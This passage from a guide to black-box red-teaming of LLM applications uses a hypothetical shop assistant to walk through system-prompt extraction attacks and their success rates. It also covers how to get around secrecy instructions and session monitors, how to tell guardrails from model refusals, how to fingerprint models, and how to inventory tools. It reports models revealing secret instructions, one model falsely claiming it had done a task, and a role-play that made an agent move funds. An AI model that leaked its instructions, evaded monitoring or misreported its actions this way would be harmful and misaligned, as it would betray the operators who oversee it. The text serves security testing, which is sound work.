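| Summary for documentation | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 1.41 × √(2.08 ÷ 4) = 1.02 | 1.52 |
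| Reflection on guidelines | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 | 1.41 × √(2.08 ÷ 1) = 2.04 | 2.04 |

JustAsk tries reflection again, because one failure is weak evidence. If reflection fails a second time, *N* rises to 9 and the scores become 1.55 for the summary and 1.48 for reflection, so JustAsk goes back to the summary.

The published procedure doesn't quite fit this account. Its pseudocode ends the run at the first success. If the system followed it literally, every strategy would have a success rate of zero until the run ended, so the formula would pick the strategy with the fewest attempts. The paper's logs show some runs continuing after a success, so the working system probably differs from the pseudocode. The budget is also only 20 attempts per target, too few to try all 28 strategies once.

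An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 gives some idea of what the rule adds. Zheng and colleagues compared the full JustAsk system with an agent that chose strategies at random and one that made a plain request. With three attempts, the plain request scored 0.801, ahead of JustAsk at 0.756 and random choice at 0.713. With five, JustAsk rose to 0.867 while the plain request stayed at 0.800. With ten, JustAsk reached 0.889 and random choice 0.867. The rule therefore seems to save a few attempts rather than find things that more random attempts would miss.

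### What JustAsk recovered from 41 models

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercially available models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. They report success on all of them, and the number of turns depended on the type of model:

| Type of model | Models | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, available only as a service | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open-weight, available to download | 23 | 2.4 |
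| Versions modified by the community | 6 | 1.3 |

Thirty-three of the models answered a single request to reflect on their instructions. The other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, needed longer conversations, including one of 11 turns with GPT-5.2-codex. Persuasion sometimes backfired. When JustAsk mentioned a compliance standard, Claude Opus 4.5 replied that the framing implied it should share internal details, and gave only part of what JustAsk wanted.

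The 100% success rate only means that different attempts on the same model produced similar text, with an agreement score of at least 0.7. The attempts could agree and still be wrong about the hidden prompt. At a threshold of 0.85, the rate falls to 46.3%. The targets were also bare models rather than finished applications, so some may have had little or no hidden prompt to recover.

The researchers' own grading of the results is more informative. The last column of this table shows what a tester might get from Oakline at each grade.

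| Quality | Share of models | What JustAsk recovered | Equivalent for Oakline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 2% | The prompt's actual text, from one model (Grok) | The developer's sentence about refunds |
| Strong | 29% | Specific rules and their order of priority, in other words | "I can refund up to $50, and staff handle the rest" |
| Weak | 68% | The model's identity and general principles | "I help customers and decline harmful requests" |

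A weak result adds nothing to a target profile, because almost any assistant would give the same answer. By these figures, about three in ten models revealed something a tester could use.

Results from a full product can be much more specific. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, consists of a main agent and several subagents. The main agent disclosed its instructions when asked, then got the subagents to disclose theirs after they had initially refused. The recovered text included a rule that the subagent for exploring code must not change files, and rules against certain risky commands for the subagent that runs commands. A tester could immediately design attacks to break these rules.

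### ExtraHerO: filling in a template

JustAsk mostly decides how to ask. ExtraHerO, the system that Li and colleagues built, also decides what to ask about. It starts from a template of the parts that agents' prompts usually contain:

- the agent's role and task
- the format of its input
- its workflow
- the format of its output
- its tools, each with a name, arguments, purpose and typical use
- constraints and special cases

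ExtraHerO first asks the target about the prompt as a whole and produces a rough draft, then refines the draft part by part. For each part, one LLM writes a question and another reads the reply, updates the draft, and notes what is still missing. This note guides the next question. The paper calls it a "text gradient", by analogy with the gradients used to adjust a model during training. Questions can cover the components of the prompt, the number of items in a list, the details of an item, its use, or the order of steps. Each finished part is added to the draft so that later questions can refer to it. At the end, an LLM combines the parts into one prompt.

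On Oakline, a first reply might mention refunds. The note would then list the refund tool's name and arguments as missing from the draft, and the next question would be about them.

A third LLM, the evaluator, decides when to stop. After each round, it calculates the information gain, which is the number of new tokens in the draft divided by the number of distinct tokens in the previous draft. If a draft of 200 distinct tokens gains 10 new ones, the information gain is 5%. The evaluator also measures how similar each note is to the previous one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. It compares both figures over the last few rounds with thresholds, which worked best at 15% and 0.90.

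| Information gain in recent rounds | Similarity of the notes | What ExtraHerO does |
|---|---|---|
| Always below 15% | Always 0.90 or more | Stops, because it has probably found what it can |
| 15% or more at least once | Always 0.90 or more | Restarts from a different angle |
| Any | Below 0.90 at least once | Continues |

ExtraHerO restarts when the draft keeps growing but the list of gaps stays the same, because the new text isn't filling the gaps and the model is probably inventing it. On a restart, ExtraHerO keeps what it has learned and tells the question-writer to explore something else. It also tells the question-writer that recent questions found no new details, which is the opposite of the condition that triggers the restart.

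An ablation supports using the system's components together. Searching the template part by part without the stopping and restart rules reduced the share of key terms recovered from 17.08% to 13.55%. The full system recovered 21.47%. Li and colleagues suggest that without those rules, the search gets stuck on one part of the template.

### Longer prompts and less visible output

Li and colleagues built ExtraHerO because they expected older attacks to do badly on modern products. To check this, they tried a simple attack that asks for the instructions directly on 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity:

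| Level | Approximate length in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A persona |
| 2 | 250 | A persona plus output formats or tools |
| 3 | 500 | A persona, formats, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 | The contents of level 3 plus defences against extraction |
| 5 | 4,000 or more | Prompts from real products, often with all of these |

The simple attack recovered gradually less at each level, on all five measures of accuracy. This decline is a reason to distrust success rates from collections of short personas. Length may not be the cause, though, because the later levels also add tools, logic and defences.

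In a second test, the researchers made the model write its reasoning, a record of its tool calls and a final answer, then hid everything except the answer. The attack's results got worse again, most of all on a measure of overall meaning. Oakline also hides its tool calls from the customer. An agent may show even less, perhaps only the button it clicks.

### How much ExtraHerO recovered

The main experiment used the same 150 prompts in a chatbot. Li and colleagues scored the overall similarity in meaning between the real and extracted prompts. For a second score, which is closer to what a tester needs, they had an LLM list the key terms in each real prompt, including tool names, arguments and constraints, and counted how many appeared in the extracted version.

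ExtraHerO scored 75.07% on meaning and 30.89% on key terms. Among older methods, PRSA scored highest on meaning, at 62.57%. The highest score on key terms was 19.96%, from an attack that supplies the opening words of a typical prompt and asks the model to continue. Output2prompt scored 41.01% on meaning and 0.34% on key terms, but this probably understates what it can do, because the researchers gave it replies to only four questions and it is supposed to need about 64.

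On average, the best method missed more than two-thirds of the key terms, but results varied widely between prompts. ExtraHerO recovered every key term from the stock-control bot, including three tool names and the rule to check demand when stock falls below ten units. But it also listed duties that the bot didn't have, such as regulatory compliance. A tester who copied this list into the profile would then test rules that don't exist.

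The researchers also attacked six agents that operate phones, websites or computers through the screen. They put each question on a web page as visible text, and the agent typed its answer into a box on the page.

| Agent | Platform | Similarity in meaning | Key terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82.49% | 76.92% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 82.50% | 33.33% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86.19% | 26.67% |
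| SeeAct | Web | 77.98% | 4.00% |
| Agent-S | Computer | 86.80% | 34.62% |
| UFO | Computer | 79.32% | 17.07% |

Older methods recovered no key terms in most of these tests. Li and colleagues attribute ExtraHerO's low score on SeeAct to the application's very wordy tool descriptions, which ExtraHerO condensed. The SeeAct result is also a reason not to rely on similarity in meaning, because ExtraHerO scored 78% on that measure while missing 96% of the key terms.

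These agents could type, so the attacker still had a way to get text out of them. An agent that can only click or move files would be much harder to question, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

All of these results come from one underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. The researchers chose it because it follows complicated instructions reliably, but that reliability may also make it easier to question. It is still unknown whether ExtraHerO would do as well on newer models.

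### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, using prompts whose text they knew. With no defence, the extracted text had an average similarity to the real prompt of 0.719. A simple request not to share the configuration reduced this to 0.676. A much longer instruction, which listed the known types of attack and gave the model a fixed refusal, reduced it to 0.587. The simple request slightly increased similarity for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.600 to 0.616.

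ExtraHerO's results suggest that a simple instruction is more useful than these figures indicate. When Li and colleagues added one, ExtraHerO's score for similarity in meaning fell only from 81.41% to 72.64%, about as small a drop as in the JustAsk test, but its score for key terms fell from 49.90% to 14.60%. (Both starting scores are higher than in the main chatbot test, presumably because the researchers used a different selection of prompts.) The instruction hid most of the specific terms but left the general description exposed. JustAsk's test measured only similarity in meaning, so it could have missed the same effect.

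Yang and colleagues suggest why these instructions fail. When an LLM writes a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences it. In successful extractions, the model's attention went mostly to the attacker's message and hardly at all to the defensive instruction, starting from the first token of the reply. In failed ones, the instruction kept more of its influence. This pattern held across three small open models, but it alone doesn't prove that attention caused the leaks.

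Developers can also make the instruction stronger without access to the model's internals. The "sandwich" defence in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) puts warnings before and after the system prompt. *PSM* (2025) adds a short protective text at the end, which an LLM improves by trying versions on the model. Zheng and colleagues call their long instruction the practical upper limit for defences of this kind, but they didn't compare it with an optimised text like PSM's, so the limit may well be higher.

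### Defences outside the prompt

An output filter compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if too much of the text matches. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito found that such filters don't generally prevent extraction. One reason is that a translated or rearranged prompt keeps the same rules but few of the original word sequences. Hui and colleagues designed PLeak to exploit this by asking for the prompt in an altered form and then reversing the change.

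PromptKeeper looks for statistical signs that a reply reveals the prompt, and replaces suspicious replies with ones the model writes under a dummy prompt. This could badly mislead a tester, because the replacement looks like a normal answer but reflects the wrong instructions, whereas a refusal would show that something blocked the question.

Other defences, such as ProxyPrompt and SysVec (both from 2025), replace the prompt's text with an equivalent set of numbers, so the model behaves much as before but has no original wording to repeat. Both require access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a model from OpenAI could not install them, but OpenAI could.

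Yang and colleagues compared seven defences on three small open models, using 50 realistic system prompts. An LLM rated leakage (10 is worst) and the quality of answers to normal questions (10 is best), each from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Leakage | Quality of normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added instruction | 5.25–7.09 | 6.00–7.63 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.53–5.85 | 3.99–5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation (unreadable prompt) | 1.12–1.14 | 4.34–5.34 |
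| SysVec (unreadable prompt) | 1.08–1.95 | 3.98–4.36 |

The unreadable prompts nearly stopped the leaks but made the applications noticeably worse at their tasks. The researchers' own defence, AREA, keeps the readable prompt and adds trained numbers after the defensive instruction to direct the model's attention back to it. They report similar protection to the unreadable prompts, with over 33% better usability. AREA also requires access to the model. For now, testers of small products will probably encounter added instructions and filters much more often than any of these defences.

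### Defences that watch the whole conversation

A defender can detect an adaptive search by the number of similar messages it sends. Nayan and colleagues' system, AdvGuard, first checks each message on its own for signs of extraction. It also links messages with similar meanings, and when a large cluster forms, a classifier checks whether the pattern looks like an attack. If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

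AdvGuard detected between 91.14% and 100% of attack messages mixed into normal traffic, and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. Against two automated attacks, PLeak and the newer LeakAgent, it reduced exact recovery of the prompt to between 0% and 1%. The tested models were small or old, including GPT-2 from 2019, but AdvGuard doesn't use the model's internals, so their size and age probably matter less than they would for other defences.

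But the cluster check starts only after 30 related messages. JustAsk stops at 20 attempts, and most of its targets answered the first one. Against such a short search, AdvGuard would depend almost entirely on its check of single messages. AdvGuard also keeps a separate record for each session and doesn't try to detect attackers who spread their messages over several. The cluster check would therefore rarely be triggered by a tester who opens a new session for every question, which is good practice for other reasons too.

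Extraction can still get an account blocked, so the tester should finish the ordinary questions first and use a separate test account for this work. If the client wants to know whether its monitoring works, the tester should also run one long search in a single session.

Even a perfect defence would hide only the text of Oakline's prompt. The tester could still work out the $50 limit by seeing which refunds Oakline passes to staff.

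## Mapping what the application refuses and which part refuses

An application's refusal boundary is the line between what it does and the similar things it declines to do. To find the boundary for a given rule, a tester starts with a plainly allowed request and changes one thing at a time until the application declines. Working out which component refused is harder, because an Oakline customer sees a refusal in the same chat window whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of the model.

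### Paired probes

A paired probe is two messages that differ in one respect. If Oakline answers one and declines the other, that difference is probably the reason.

| What differs | Plainly allowed | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | How to clean an oak table from this shop | How to clean an oak table from another shop |
| Requested action | An explanation of how returns work | The start of an actual return |
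| Claimed role | A customer asks who approves large refunds | Someone who claims to work at the shop asks the same thing |
| Level of detail | The day a sofa will arrive | The driver's name and route |

A tester who starts from a request that Oakline can definitely handle is less likely to mistake a failure for a refusal. *SoK*, which reviews 272 studies of attacks and defences, found that a low attack success rate sometimes meant only that the model couldn't carry out the disguised request.

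If the limit is a number, the tester can find it by repeatedly trying the midpoint between the highest value accepted and the lowest refused. Suppose Oakline refunds a $40 test order and passes an $80 one to staff. The tester could then try orders of $60, $50, $55, $52 and $51 and find that the limit is $50. But if Oakline refunded the $60 order by mistake, every later test would fall between $60 and $80 and miss the limit.

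Pairs only test rules that the tester already suspects. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for refused topics without a starting list. The program writes the opening words of the model's reply so that the model continues with a list of sensitive topics, then uses each topic to prompt another list. To check a topic, the program has the model write six requests about it and then answer them. The topic counts as refused if the model refuses at least half the time.

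The researchers tried this on Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data covers 36 kinds of request to refuse. The program found 30 of them within 1,000 prompts. (The abstract says 31, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30.) Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts.

A customer can't write the start of Oakline's replies, so asking the application outright what it refuses is more practical. Asking takes little effort and suggests topics to test, but it missed the politically sensitive topics that the program found in DeepSeek-R1. Some of the refusals the application lists may also be made up, so the tester should check each one with a pair of prompts.

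The check has to resemble a real request. Rager and colleagues first asked about each topic using a fixed question, such as what the model thought of it. These questions revealed refusals about fraud and misinformation but missed those that depend on the kind of request, such as asking about the model's personal preferences. Similarly, asking Oakline for its opinion of refunds won't reveal a limit on paying them.

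### How many times to ask

The same message can get an answer one time and a refusal the next, because a model usually generates each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much, but a tester of a finished product usually can't see or change it.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures, and an LLM labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew replies with different labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall result 92.5% of the time.

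Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and partly to the LLM that labelled the replies. A tester who uses an LLM to recognise refusals should therefore expect it to cause some of the variation.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, probably because it is unclear whether they are harmful. Business rules also have unclear boundaries. In Oakline's case, for example, it is unclear whether describing a rival without using its name counts as naming it, so the model's replies to such requests may well vary a lot.

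Suppose Oakline answers a question ten times out of ten. Its true refusal rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the tries are independent, the chance of *n* answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest refusal rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With ten tries, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so *p* is about 26%. This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, so at any higher refusal rate, ten answers in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

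| Tries without a refusal | Refusal rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

The formula also applies when an application refuses every attempt. If Oakline declines a request ten times out of ten, it might still grant the request up to 26% of the time, so a rule that fails one time in five could appear reliable in a short test.

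Repeated tries are not independent if the application saves a reply and sends it again. Some filters also return the same result for the same text every time, so sending them a blocked message ten times counts as one try. Rewording the message each time fixes this, but the bound then applies to the range of wordings the tester used, not to one exact message.

A tester might use three tries per message to scan many topics, then at least ten on each side of any boundary that matters. If Oakline refuses one message in a pair in two of ten tries and the other in none, the difference could easily be due to chance.

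### Four sources of refusal

A refusal can come from the model's training, a rule in the system prompt, an input guardrail, an output guardrail, or a service behind a tool, such as the one that caps Oakline's refunds at $100. Each source leaves evidence, but other causes can usually produce the same evidence.

| Source | Evidence for it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | The request is one that most assistants refuse, and the wording is typical of a known model | The system prompt repeats the ban, or a guardrail's message imitates the model |
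| System prompt | The request is harmless and only this business would object, and the wording changes to fit the conversation | The developer has added a filter for the same topic, and a model writes its refusals |
| Input guardrail | Different messages get an identical reply, quickly | The system prompt dictates a fixed refusal, or the application saves replies |
| Output guardrail | The answer stops midway or disappears, or a stock message arrives after the time a full answer would take | The reply hit a length limit, the connection dropped, or the model changed course |

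Identically worded refusals can come from a guardrail or from a model that developers have told exactly what to say when it refuses. Repeating the request in another language may help tell the two apart. A message stored in the application's code will probably still be in English, while a model may translate its fixed refusal into the language of the request.

*MasterKey* (2023), an early study of chatbot jailbreaks, used response time as its main evidence. A model writes one token at a time, so longer answers take more time. The researchers confirmed this on four chatbots, then used it to investigate two of them, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

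The researchers combined an ordinary request with a forbidden one in one message. When the forbidden request came last, the refusal took about as long as a normal answer, which suggested that nothing had rejected the message on arrival. When it came first, Bard refused within 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.4 to 10.5 seconds for normal answers. Bing Chat showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that both services checked the output while the model was writing it and stopped as soon as they detected a violation.

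But the timings would look much the same if the model itself had refused. When the forbidden request comes last, the model spends time writing the ordinary answer before it refuses, whereas it can refuse in a sentence and stop if the forbidden request comes first. The study simplified the chatbot to a generator and a separate moderator, which largely excluded this explanation.

*MasterKey* also points out that timing reveals nothing if a service detects a bad message but generates the whole answer anyway. A fast filter is also hard to detect by timing. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier filter added only a modest delay, which ordinary variation in network speed could hide. Response times vary even more for models that reason before they answer. A tester should therefore compare typical response times over many tries and treat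 a difference as a clue.

Another of the study's tests gives better evidence about input filters. The researchers asked about a forbidden subject but allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. The chatbots answered normally, so no input filter was blocking that subject. A tester can also do the reverse and send a harmless message whose answer would contain something forbidden.

### Identifying a known guardrail

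Many developers use a ready-made guardrail instead of writing their own. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes AP-Test, which checks whether an application uses a particular guardrail by sending harmless messages that only that guardrail would block.

1. AP-Test starts with 50 simple questions and a copy of the guardrail it is looking for, such as Meta's LlamaGuard.
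2. It adds 32 tokens before each question and adjusts them until the guardrail wrongly flags the message as unsafe. At the same time, it keeps the message safe according to a separate classifier, so that other guardrails and the model are unlikely to object.
3. To test for an input guardrail, it sends these messages to the application and counts the refusals.
4. To test for an output guardrail, it asks the application to repeat each message, so that the text also appears in the reply.

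AP-Test then compares the application's refusal rate, *r*, with the rate when it tests the guardrail alone, *r*ₜ:

Match score = (min(*r*, *r*ₜ) ÷ *r*ₜ)²

A score above 0.5 counts as a match. For example, if the guardrail alone blocks 90% of the messages and the application refuses 72%, the score is (0.72 ÷ 0.90)² = 0.64, a match. If the application refuses 45%, the score is 0.25.

AP-Test checked applications built on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o for four guardrails. For each model, it correctly classified one version with no guardrail and ten with different guardrails. It also correctly classified 36 versions with various combinations of input and output guardrails. Output guardrails were slightly harder to identify because the model doesn't always repeat the message exactly. One wrong candidate scored 0.44, close to the threshold.

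The harmless questions were essential. Without them, 78% to 98% of the messages designed for LlamaGuard 3 also set off the other three guardrails, compared with at most 4% when the questions were used.

AP-Test needs a copy of a guardrail to design its messages, so it can't detect a company's private guardrail. The researchers also left out filters based on fixed rules. AP-Test therefore probably doesn't cover Oakline's card filter. A tester can still use the same principle to design a harmless message that only the suspected component would reject.

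Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, tried to copy unknown guardrails instead of identifying them. They trained a small model to imitate the decisions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and focused on cases where the copy and the original disagreed most. The attack cost less than $85 in fees, and they report that the copies matched over 92% of the services' rules.

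That figure comes from multiple-choice questions about ethical values, so it doesn't show that the copies would refuse the same requests as the originals. On one set of jailbreak attempts, the copy of ChatGPT had a worse toxicity score than the original, 0.201 compared with 0.025. The bigger problem for locating a refusal is that Yao and colleagues queried each service as a whole, so each copy mixes the model's own refusals with those of any filter around it.

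### Identifying the underlying model

If the tester knows which model Oakline runs on, they can ask that model the same question without the shop's instructions. If the bare model readily names rival furniture shops and Oakline won't, the refusal must come from something the shop added, not from the model's training.

Asking the model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that most models couldn't identify their own version, and several gave the wrong name. Upstage's SOLAR, for example, identified itself as GPT-3. The researchers attribute these errors to training on text from other companies' models. A system prompt can also give the model a false name.

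LLMmap sends eight questions instead and compares the replies with those of known models. Its designers looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently, whatever its system prompt. Harmful requests work well because each model has its own way of refusing, which stays the same across system prompts. The others include questions about controversial topics and messages that mix languages. A small neural network examines the eight replies together. In the designers' own tests, it identified the correct model version out of 42 over 95% of the time.

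LLMmap did much worse in a later comparison. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, many of them from public collections of instructions for coding, shopping or medical assistants. LLMmap chose the right model from 27 candidates 36.6% of the time. When the researchers gave it example replies from the other system prompts and reduced the candidates to 12, it reached 57.4%.

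Guardrails would block many of LLMmap's questions too. A filter for off-topic messages rejected 133 of 144 attempts, because a question about ethics, for example, is off topic for an assistant that covers Docker software. A tester who sent the same questions to Oakline might receive only guardrail messages and learn nothing about the model.

The researchers' alternative, AdaptPrint, asks about the application's own subject. For Oakline, it might ask how to choose between two sofas for a small flat with a dog. It then compares the reply with the candidates' behaviour in three ways:

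- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the beginning of Oakline's reply and continues it.
- Oakline and each candidate answer a follow-up question about Oakline's reply.

The candidate with the most similar text overall is the likely match. AdaptPrint uses the target's text as a starting point because, in a small preliminary test, a model's own earlier replies were generally more predictable to it than other models' replies. With three initial questions, AdaptPrint chose the right model 80.6% of the time and had it among the top three 90.3% of the time. With one initial question, it chose the right model between 56.0% and 65.7% of the time. The off-topic filter rejected only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions.

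The right model was always among the candidates in these main tests. Most candidates were also small or inexpensive, so the results may not hold for the largest models. If AdaptPrint gives Oakline's tester two close matches, the tester should ask both bare models about rival shops.

### Why the attack generator needs this

Each component works from different text, so the attack generator has to know which one refused before it can decide what to change.

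Suppose the target profile lists Oakline's card filter as a rule that the model follows. The generator writes a series of moving stories, each containing a card number, to persuade the model to make an exception. The filter blocks every story before it reaches the model. After each refusal, the generator makes the next story more persuasive, until the test's budget runs out. The final report then lists the model as resistant to persuasion, although the test never measured this.

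The client needs to know which part refuses in order to fix problems, because rewriting the system prompt won't repair a faulty filter, and the model won't start following a rule about competitors if only the filter is replaced.

### Telling Oakline's card filter from its competitor rule

The tester now suspects that Oakline refuses requests that involve card numbers or naming other shops. Six pairs can show which component causes each refusal. The card number should be one that payment companies publish for testing, which doesn't belong to a real customer.

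| Pair | First message | Second message | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A question about delivery | The same question with a card number | An answer, then a fixed message |
| 2 | The delivery question with the card number | The same, with one digit changed | The fixed message, then an answer |
| 3 | The delivery question with the card number | A question about paint with the card number | The same fixed message both times |
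| 4 | Which of this shop's sofas suit a small flat | Which other shops' sofas suit a small flat | An answer, then usually a polite refusal in varying words |
| 5 | A delivery question that mentions the customer's old sofa | The same, but naming the rival that sold the sofa | An answer both times |
| 6 | A request to repeat a sentence about this shop | The same, with the rival's name in the sentence | The exact sentence, then a version that says "another shop" |

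These pairs need only ten different messages, because the first three pairs share one. Trying each one ten times takes 100 messages, and the tester should slightly reword the ones with card numbers each time.

Pair 2 is the best evidence about which part refuses the card numbers. The last digit of a card number is a check digit calculated from the others, so changing any single digit makes the number invalid. A model is unlikely to do this calculation before deciding whether to answer a question about delivery, while a filter can do it easily. Pair 3 shows that the rest of the message makes no difference. An output guardrail is also unlikely to be the cause, since an answer about delivery times does not need to include the card number.

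The competitor rule behaves differently. Pair 5 shows that Oakline accepts messages containing the rival's name, so an input filter isn't blocking it. Pair 6 is less clear, because an output guardrail could have replaced the name. But if Oakline recommends the rival it left unnamed in pair 6 in one of the ten tries of pair 4, the model is probably applying the rule itself, and inconsistently, because a filter with a list of names would have caught the name both times. General assistants discuss furniture shops freely, so the rule is much more likely to come from the system prompt than from training.

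In the profile, the tester records an input guardrail that blocked card numbers in every try, and a probable system prompt rule against naming competitors that held in nine of ten tries. The tester also includes the tenth reply in the results, because an ordinary question was enough to break the rule.

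## Finding connected tools, data sources and other agents

The tester now knows that Oakline can obtain order data and that it offers refunds, but not whether it pays them itself or what else it can reach. To find out, the tester builds an inventory of everything the target can read or change, with evidence for each entry. The evidence matters because a model can describe tools that don't exist and omit real ones.

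### Asking what it can do

The easiest probe is to ask the application what it can look up or do for a customer, and then what information it needs for each task.

Prompt extraction sometimes reveals an application's tools too. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) built an assistant for reading stored documents. Some requests for its system message also returned its tool descriptions. The system message included the line "You can do anything", although the assistant had only a few tools for handling documents, so it might well overstate its abilities if a tester asked about them.

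Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) is a vendor's account of how much a program can learn by asking. The company built a finance assistant for internal research and questioned it with a profiling program that it sells. It reports that the profiler learned all of this through conversation:

- the names of four tools, which verify a user, check a balance, withdraw funds and query a database
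- the structure of the database
- which tools depend on the user having logged in
- the content filter's settings, which blocked exactly three keywords
- the absence of any limit on how fast a user could send requests

The profiler also reported an average wallet balance of $13,622.87. This is customer data rather than a tool description, so the profiler had presumably already got the assistant to query the database.

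Palo Alto Networks doesn't say how many messages this took or how often the profiler was wrong. It reports that the assistant's risk score was 11 out of 100 with a stock attack library and 71 with a scan based on the profile. But the second scan also kept adapting its attacks, so the profile may explain only part of the difference. The stock attacks had also made the assistant disclose its tools in 51.9% of attempts, so the names were fairly easy to get, but the library didn't use them.

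### Tasks that need a tool

The model can't answer some questions without outside data. When the tester asked where the lamp was, Oakline gave the lamp's price, although the tester had supplied only an order number. The price must have come from the shop's records, but not necessarily through a tool, because an application can paste a customer's recent orders into the prompt when the chat opens. To check, the tester can change the delivery address on the shop's website during the conversation and ask again. If the reply contains the new address, Oakline probably looked it up.

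A similar trick can show whether Oakline searches the help articles or has their text in its system prompt. If the shop agrees to publish a test article about an invented brand of wood polish, and Oakline can then describe the polish, it must be reading the articles as they change.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* points out that an agent may choose a related tool instead of the right one, or lose details when it turns a question into search terms. The tester should try several wordings, including words from the document's title, before recording that the target can't reach the document.

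Citations, errors and delays can also reveal connected tools and data sources. A link to a help article suggests a connected data source, but models can invent links, so the tester should open it to check that the article exists. If Oakline gives different errors for an order number that is too short and one that doesn't exist, code is probably checking the number. A slow reply may mean that the application called a tool, but as with refusals, timing is only a clue.

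The best sign is a change outside the chat, such as a refund that arrives on a test card.

### Grading the evidence

| Grade | Evidence | On Oakline | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The target names a tool | It mentions refunds when the tester asks what it can do | The model may be guessing what a shop assistant usually does |
| Moderate | It describes the same parameters in several fresh sessions | It always asks for an order number and an amount | Any refund needs these, so guesses would agree too |
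| Strong | A harmless call has an effect that the tester can observe | A $5 refund arrives on the test card | A member of staff may have paid it |

Unusual details are more convincing than consistency alone. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a tool definition gives the type of each parameter and which ones the model must supply, so a tester can ask about these too. If the target keeps asking for a four-letter reason code that no stranger would guess, the code probably comes from a real definition. The tester can also ask about a tool that almost certainly doesn't exist, such as one that books a plumber. If Oakline describes that tool in detail as well, its other descriptions are weak evidence that those tools exist.

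A trace, a record of the application's internal steps, would settle most doubts. Promptfoo, which makes an open-source testing tool, explains in *How to red team LLM Agents* that a trace shows what an agent actually called, as opposed to what it said it did. A black-box tester can't see the trace, but the client can. Promptfoo's software can give the trace to the grader while hiding it from the program that writes the attacks, so the attacks still rely only on what an outsider could know.

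### Invented tools and missing ones

Suppose the tester asks Oakline to move a delivery to Thursday, and it replies that it has done so. The test account still shows Tuesday, because Oakline has no tool for changing deliveries. A tester who read only the reply would wrongly add such a tool to the inventory.

Testers may miss real tools more often than they record false ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to recover the full set-up of 810 artificial applications, each made of three to six cooperating agents. They could only send messages and read the final answers. Depending on the model, they identified between 35% and 71% of the tools. They also identified 54% of the tools in ten applications built with the CrewAI framework and 59% in ten built on the Coze platform. They found no tools in two of the CrewAI applications.

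When Wang and colleagues counted only the attempts that returned usable information, they got at least 93% of the tools right, so most of the failures were missing answers. They repeated their questions in different forms and kept what the answers had in common, which removed many made-up answers. But they built the artificial applications from 21 common tools, and their program matched each name to the closest tool in a known pool. A tester of a private product has no such pool, so more false names would probably get through.

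A model may also withhold information because its instructions tell it to. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, covers tests on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building groups of agents. Amazon's default instructions forbid the main agent from disclosing its tools or naming the other agents. The researchers asked for general descriptions instead and learned enough to work out what each agent did. One agent gave the purpose, inputs and outputs of its tools, which are more useful for an inventory than the names. Wang and colleagues found that instructions to refuse such questions made almost no difference to how many tools they identified.

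Gaps also arise when the developer holds back tool definitions. With *ToolRegistry* (2025), a library for managing tools, the model may start with only a tool's name and a one-sentence description, so it may be vague about the parameters of a real tool. Requesting a task that needs the tool may make the model load the full definition.

Finally, an application may offer some tools only to certain users. If staff use Oakline through their own portal, it might have a fourth tool there that the tester could not find from a customer account. The tester should ask the client for a test account for each type of user, and note in the inventory which account each entry came from.

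### Precautions before calling a tool

Questions about a tool are usually harmless, but using one can change real records. In a later attack on its finance assistant, Palo Alto Networks used a role-play that made it report moving $440,000 across 88 wallets. The model could have made this up, but the logs showed that the balances had changed. A tester of a live product needs to prevent this kind of surprise:

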